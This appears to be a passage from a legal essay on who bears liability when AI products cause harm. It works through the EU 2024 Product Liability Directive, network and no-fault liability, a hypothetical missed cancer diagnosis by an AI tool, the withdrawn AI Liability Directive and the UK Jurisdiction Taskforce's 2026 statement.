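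Wagner explains the new rules by the principle that liability should follow control. When software takes over from the driver, the manufacturer decides how the car behaves and should face the full cost of accidents. Howells gives almost the opposite reason, that the manufacturer released something it could not control. The difference matters for a product that learns without a connection to its maker, such as a robotic lawnmower that never goes online. The maker probably loses control of the mower at sale, so the maker can again argue that the defect arose later. Someone injured by the mower would still need Howells's argument that the potential for harm was there from the start, and could cite Article 7(2)(c) in support.

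The 2024 Directive also makes the cyclist's case easier to prove. Under Article 9, once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the manufacturer must disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and can protect trade secrets. It can also order the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which matters if there are millions of lines of data.

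If the manufacturer does not comply, Article 10(2) requires the court to presume that the car was defective. The same presumption applies if the car did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this type of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Failing to brake for a visible cyclist may well be an obvious malfunction. If so, she would not have to explain what the braking system had learned. Once she establishes a defect, the court must also presume under Article 10(3) that the defect caused the damage, if the damage is typical of that defect.

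If a claimant still faces excessive technical difficulties in proving her case after disclosure, but shows that what she alleges is likely, Article 10(4) requires the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both. This may help claimants less in Ireland, where they generally need to show only that something is more likely than not in civil cases, than in countries that demand greater certainty. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. The ten-year limit on claims also still applies even if the brake changed recently, unless the change was substantial enough to restart the period under Article 17.

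### What remains of the defence

The 2024 Directive keeps the development risks defence in Article 11(1)(e), but the relevant knowledge now includes what becomes known while the manufacturer still controls the product. If other owners of a car report a problem a month before it causes an accident, a manufacturer that can still update the car should lose the defence. Because the article refers to knowledge at the time of sale "or" during the period of control, a manufacturer might argue that it can choose the earlier date. That reading would fit badly with the other rules on control, which extend a manufacturer's responsibility beyond the sale.

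The article does not say whether knowing that AI can make mistakes counts as knowing about the defect, so lawyers can repeat the argument about *Commission v United Kingdom* under the new text.

In *Developing product liability networks for AI systems in the medical context*, Devenney and Howells (2025) discuss the amended EU regime, negligence, and a proposed strict regime for high-risk AI. They prefer strict liability for all products. The scope of the 2024 Directive appears to suit that preference, because the same test of defect applies to a kettle and to a car that learns. The Directive also keeps the defence for unknown risks, which is harder to reconcile with what Howells wanted in 1999.

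Article 18 of the 2024 Directive lets member states go part of the way towards abolishing the defence. A state that already holds producers liable for undiscoverable defects may keep that rule if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. Other states may remove the defence for specific product categories if they show that the measure serves the public interest and goes no further than necessary. They must notify the Commission and wait up to six months for its opinion. One country could therefore remove the defence for automated cars while its neighbour kept it, and the result of the cyclist's claim might depend on which country's law applied.

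## Who should pay when many parties build and run an AI system

A cyclist hit by a car that failed to brake can sue the manufacturer, because one company sold the whole car. Many connected products instead combine parts and services sold by different companies. Wendehorst (2022), in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a smart garden watering system that floods the premises. The fault could lie in the system itself, in a humidity sensor the owner bought separately, or in weather data from another provider. Each company can blame the others, and the software may have changed several times since the owner installed it.

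In *Interconnectivity and Liability* (2022), Howells and Twigg-Flesner argue that "linear" liability can no longer deal with Internet of Things products combined with AI. These are physical products that exchange data and instructions over a network. Linear liability covers contract claims and tort claims against a wrongdoer, whether or not the claim depends on fault. Howells and Twigg-Flesner call for a more creative approach that still keeps the values of consumer law and does not lower the threshold of liability because a technology is new.

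This goes further than Howells's 2019 article, in which he expected courts to solve most problems with the existing rules. Under strict liability, the owner of the flooded house does not have to prove that anyone was careless, but she still has to prove which product was defective. Treating software as a product only adds to the products that could be at fault.

### Online platforms

Howells had already argued in 2019 that one business might have to pay for another's failure. He supports making online platforms share liability by comparing them to credit card providers and package travel organisers. Credit card providers can be jointly liable for the quality of what people buy with the card, and one justification is that they vet the traders they recruit. Howells thinks this is unrealistic for networks like Visa and Mastercard, where the card issuer may never have heard of the seller. He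 thinks a better reason is that the issuer profits from the sale and can spread the cost. Package travel organisers are liable for the businesses they coordinate, partly because customers assume that the organiser endorses them.

Platforms also recruit sellers, profit from sales and can spread losses. If they had to pay for harm caused by dangerous goods, they would have a reason to screen sellers. This argument is stronger than the one about spreading losses, which would apply equally to any large company that profited from the sale, such as the courier.

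Howells accepts that making platforms liable for every supplier may be too extreme for some people. He suggests that a platform could instead be liable unless it prominently disclaims responsibility, or could only have to run fair reviews, pass on messages and handle complaints. The disclaimer would probably achieve little. Howells notes that the law on unfair terms assumes few consumers read the terms, and a bystander injured by the product would never have seen the disclaimer.

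### Strict liability for all products or only for high-risk AI

Devenney and Howells examine the problem in medicine, where AI is now used at every stage. They prefer strict liability for all products, not only high-risk AI, and end by calling for network liability or "an even more ambitious insurance-based solution". Network liability would hold the parties who supply or run a system together jointly liable, so the victim would not have to find out which one failed.

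Devenney and Howells have little confidence that Britain will lead reform, describing it as "hamstrung by Brexit" and without a real vision for its consumer law. The Law Commission considered a project on product liability and emerging technology in 2021 but decided the time was not right. The only changes the government later mentioned were adding software to the definition of a product and taking AI into account when assessing defects. The Law Commission's 2026 consultation has since addressed the definition of a product.

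The abstract does not give their reasons for preferring a rule for all products, but Howells's earlier work suggests two. A person injured by a product that regulators class as low-risk needs compensation as much as anyone else. A special regime for some products would also lead defendants to dispute which products it covers, and Howells has generally favoured bright-line rules.

However, people claiming under ordinary product liability must prove a defect, even though more of them can claim than under a strict liability rule for high-risk AI. Wendehorst points out that product liability is really liability for defects, and she reserves the term "strict liability" for rules under which it is more or less enough that the defendant's activity caused the harm. Under a rule of that kind, victims of high-risk AI would not have to prove a defect.

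### A missed diagnosis

Suppose an English hospital buys an AI tool that looks for lung cancer in scans. The developer trained it on scans from a data supplier, which had labelled some early tumours as harmless scars. The tool marks a patient's scan as clear, and a doctor agrees. A year later, another scan shows that she has cancer, which has spread.

In negligence, the obvious defendant is the doctor. Under the *Bolam* test, doctors are not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what they did and that opinion withstands logical analysis. The claim against the doctor therefore fails if it was reasonable to rely on an AI tool, as the law firm Clyde & Co explains in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, expect this to happen often. They imagine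 a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who believes that a tool is more accurate than the average specialist and would feel that overruling it was like overruling a senior colleague. They argue that as tools improve, fewer patients should be harmed, but those who are will find it harder to win compensation.

The hospital is liable if its employee was negligent. It may also be liable even if none of its staff were negligent, because it owes patients a duty that it cannot delegate. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of judges and lawyers, thinks a National Health Service trust could be liable for a fault in a tool even after taking all reasonable steps, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

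The patient could also sue the developer, which may owe her a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, hard for radiologists to spot, and harmful. She would then have to prove that a careful developer would have checked the labels. The data supplier is further removed from her, so she would find it harder to establish that it owed her a duty. Whichever party she sues, she must also show that proper care would have led to a better outcome.

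Under strict product liability, the patient would claim against the developer instead, since neither the doctor nor the hospital produced the tool. Britain's current Act probably covers the tool only if it is built into a physical product such as the scanner, whereas the EU's 2024 Directive covers it either way. The patient no longer has to show that the developer should have noticed the bad labels, but she must show that the tool was defective. One mistake is not enough to show this. Holm and colleagues imagine two systems that each identify 97% of patients with a particular cancer but miss different people. Neither is defective merely because the other would have caught a case it missed.

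The mislabelled scans therefore greatly strengthen her case, because they make the tool err systematically. If her tumour was among the 3% that any good tool would miss, she would probably lose. The disclosure rules and presumptions in the 2024 Directive would help her find out which it was. She might also have a claim against the data supplier, but this is uncertain because the Directive does not treat information as a product, yet allows a component to be intangible.

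Devenney and Howells do not specify a form of network liability in their abstract. In a simple version, the patient could sue the developer, the data supplier and the hospital together. She would have to prove that the diagnostic service was less safe than patients are entitled to expect and that it harmed her, but not whether the labels, the software or the hospital's procedures were to blame. Any of the three might have to pay her in full and then recover shares from the others. The law already makes each of several producers liable for the whole of the same damage, but only once the victim has established a claim against each of them. The network rule would help her most if something had clearly gone wrong but it was unclear where, and would not help if every part had worked as well as anyone could expect.

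A no-fault fund could pay her even then. Holm and colleagues would ask only whether the outcome was unexpected and harmful, but they acknowledge that no-fault schemes keep a requirement similar to causation. She already had cancer when the tool missed it, so the fund would still have to decide how much of her condition the delay had caused. The state, developers and manufacturers could finance the fund, which might take over her legal rights and recover money from a developer whose design was at fault.

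Howells described a related arrangement for cars in 2019. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the motor insurer pays the victim and can then claim against the manufacturer. This is easier to organise for cars than for a hospital, a developer and a data supplier with separate policies, because drivers already have to be insured.

Making the AI system itself liable would not settle who pays. The European Parliament suggested this in 2017, but Wagner (2022), in *Liability Rules for the Digital Age*, objects that the system has no money. Manufacturers or operators would have to fund or insure it, and victims would bear any loss beyond what the funds or insurance covered.

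### The AI Liability Directive

In October 2020, the European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. Wagner explains that the proposal distinguished the "frontend operator", who controls a system and benefits from its use, from the "backend operator", who continues to supply data and services and is often the manufacturer. If the cancer tool had counted as high-risk, the hospital would probably have been a frontend operator and would have had to pay even without proof of fault or a defect.

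Wagner opposes this because users have less and less influence over what such systems do. A hospital that cannot make the tool safer can reduce accidents only by using it less, and the manufacturer can bring about the same reduction in use by charging according to use. This argument also counts against including hospitals in a network, but it is less persuasive for hospitals than for passengers in an automated car, because a hospital chooses the tool, trains its staff and decides how closely doctors check the results.

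The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed on 28 September 2022, would have left each country's fault-based law in place and changed only the rules of evidence. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, its main provisions would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions. The disclosure duty applied to high-risk systems. To use the presumption, a claimant had to establish the defendant's fault, show that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, and prove that the output led to the damage. The court would then presume that the fault had caused the output, unless the defendant proved otherwise.

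If the patient had proved that the developor carelessly failed to check the labels, she would not have had to trace the effect of the bad labels through the software. But she might not have been able to use the Directive at all, because the cancer tool only advised the doctor, as many medical systems do. One of the Directive's recitals excluded harm caused by a human decision where the AI system had only given advice, on the ground that such harm is no harder to trace than usual.

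Wagner also questioned whether the proposal was needed, since it mainly targeted the same manufacturers as the revised product liability rules. The Commission listed it for withdrawal on 11 February 2025, citing "no foreseeable agreement". The announcement followed a Paris summit where US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation of AI. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) suggests that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but adds that the proposal's prospects were already poor before the summit. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, argued that the Directive would have led to fragmented rules across member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). The withdrawal became formal when the notice appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October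 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

Devenney and Howells mention "a revised negligence regime for AI" as one of the options the EU had considered. They prefer strict liability to negligence, but their abstract does not comment on the withdrawal. For someone with their preference, the withdrawal matters most where strict product liability does not apply. Strict product liability does not make a hospital liable for merely using a tool, or compensate a woman whom a recruitment system rejects because of her sex.

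### The view that English law can cope

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is much more confident about fault-based law. Its statement on AI harms appeared on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). It does not bind courts, and the Taskforce's role is to explain existing law, not to recommend reforms, as Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts* noted of the earlier draft.

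The Taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between the businesses involved and negligence to cover most of the rest. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) quotes it as seeing "no conceptual reason" why negligence cannot apply to AI. The Taskforce also identifies ways for courts to handle cases with several possible causes. If several parties each breached a duty, it may be enough that each materially contributed to the same harm. If a company failed to keep records, a court can draw inferences in the claimant's favour. Experts can also run simulations with different inputs or safeguards to show what difference these would have made.

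These methods would help the patient prove causation, but she would usually still have to prove that someone was careless. The Taskforce accepts that without negligence, the people who develop and run AI systems will generally not be liable to those with whom they have no contract. If a court dismissed her claim because everyone had taken reasonable care, English law would have resolved the case clearly, but Howells objects that she would still bear the loss. The hospital's non-delegable duty may protect some patients, but not someone who uses a diagnostic app at home.

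Negligence may also discourage developers from issuing updates, because the Taskforce thinks a developer is more likely to owe a duty if it has issued updates to deal with risks. A&O Shearman calls this view somewhat surprising but expects the risk of being sued for failing to update to outweigh any temptation to do nothing. The 2024 Directive avoids the problem by making manufacturers liable when safety updates within their control are missing. The Taskforce also concedes that courts may struggle to hold providers liable for highly autonomous AI agents unless tort law develops.

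A month before the final statement, the not-for-profit Medical Protection (2026) warned of a "widening gulf" between the law and the use of AI in healthcare. It fears that clinicians will bear all the liability when a defective system harms a patient, because the law does not clearly treat AI systems as products. This concern is a reason to extend product liability to developers, but not necessarily to adopt network liability, under which hospitals could still be sued.

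### Cost, incentives and minor contributors

Proposals for no-fault compensation fail most often because of cost, according to Holm and colleagues. New Zealand has had a scheme for all personal injuries since 1974, under which injured patients receive payments but cannot sue for damages. From 1992 they had to show medical error. A 2005 reform removed that requirement, which gave more people access to compensation but also raised its cost. A fund only for AI errors would be cheaper, but it would treat similar patients differently. A woman whose cancer was missed by an AI tool would receive a payment, while one whose doctor missed it without AI would have to prove negligence.

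Insurance is also harder to provide when many people are harmed at once. Clyde & Co warns in *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) that a defect in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims, and that insurers may not discover it until the losses have spread. This affects both strict liability and a fund, because the usual economic argument relies on businesses' liability insurance to compensate victims. Mark Geistfeld, in an abstract published by LexBlog, criticises that argument as biased in favour of strict liability for companies that distribute AI.

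Critics of no-fault schemes also say that they weaken deterrence, because nobody takes the blame. A fund that recovers its payments from careless developers would restore some deterrence, but it would have to investigate the technical questions that the patient did not have to. Network liability involves a similar choice. If the parties fix their shares in advance, a developer that cuts back on testing pays for only part of the resulting harm. If shares depend on fault, the parties must argue about who failed. The patient is still better off, because payment comes before that argument, and the companies are better placed to have it because they hold the records.

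The medical device industry groups MedTech Europe and BVMed argue in *Liability challenges in AI medical technologies* that existing law already distributes risk fairly and that any reform should avoid "undue burdens on a specific stakeholder group". This is a serious concern for firms like the data supplier in the cancer case, which might have earned a few thousand pounds from its contract but could owe the patient far more if the developer became insolvent. Contracts may not protect it, because a small firm may be unable to make larger ones accept the risk. A&O Shearman describes a similar "squeezed middle" of application developers, who may be unable to pass liability on to the companies that supply their underlying models.

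Lawmakers could cap what minor contributors pay, or make only the hospital and the developer liable for the full amount. A cap would require lawmakers to define a minor contributor, and Howells is wary of such boundaries. He favoured keeping hobbyists who charge for their designs within strict liability because they are hard to distinguish from businesses. But such a hobbyist is strictly liable only if the design is defective, whereas a data supplier in a network might have to pay for a mistake that was entirely someone else's.
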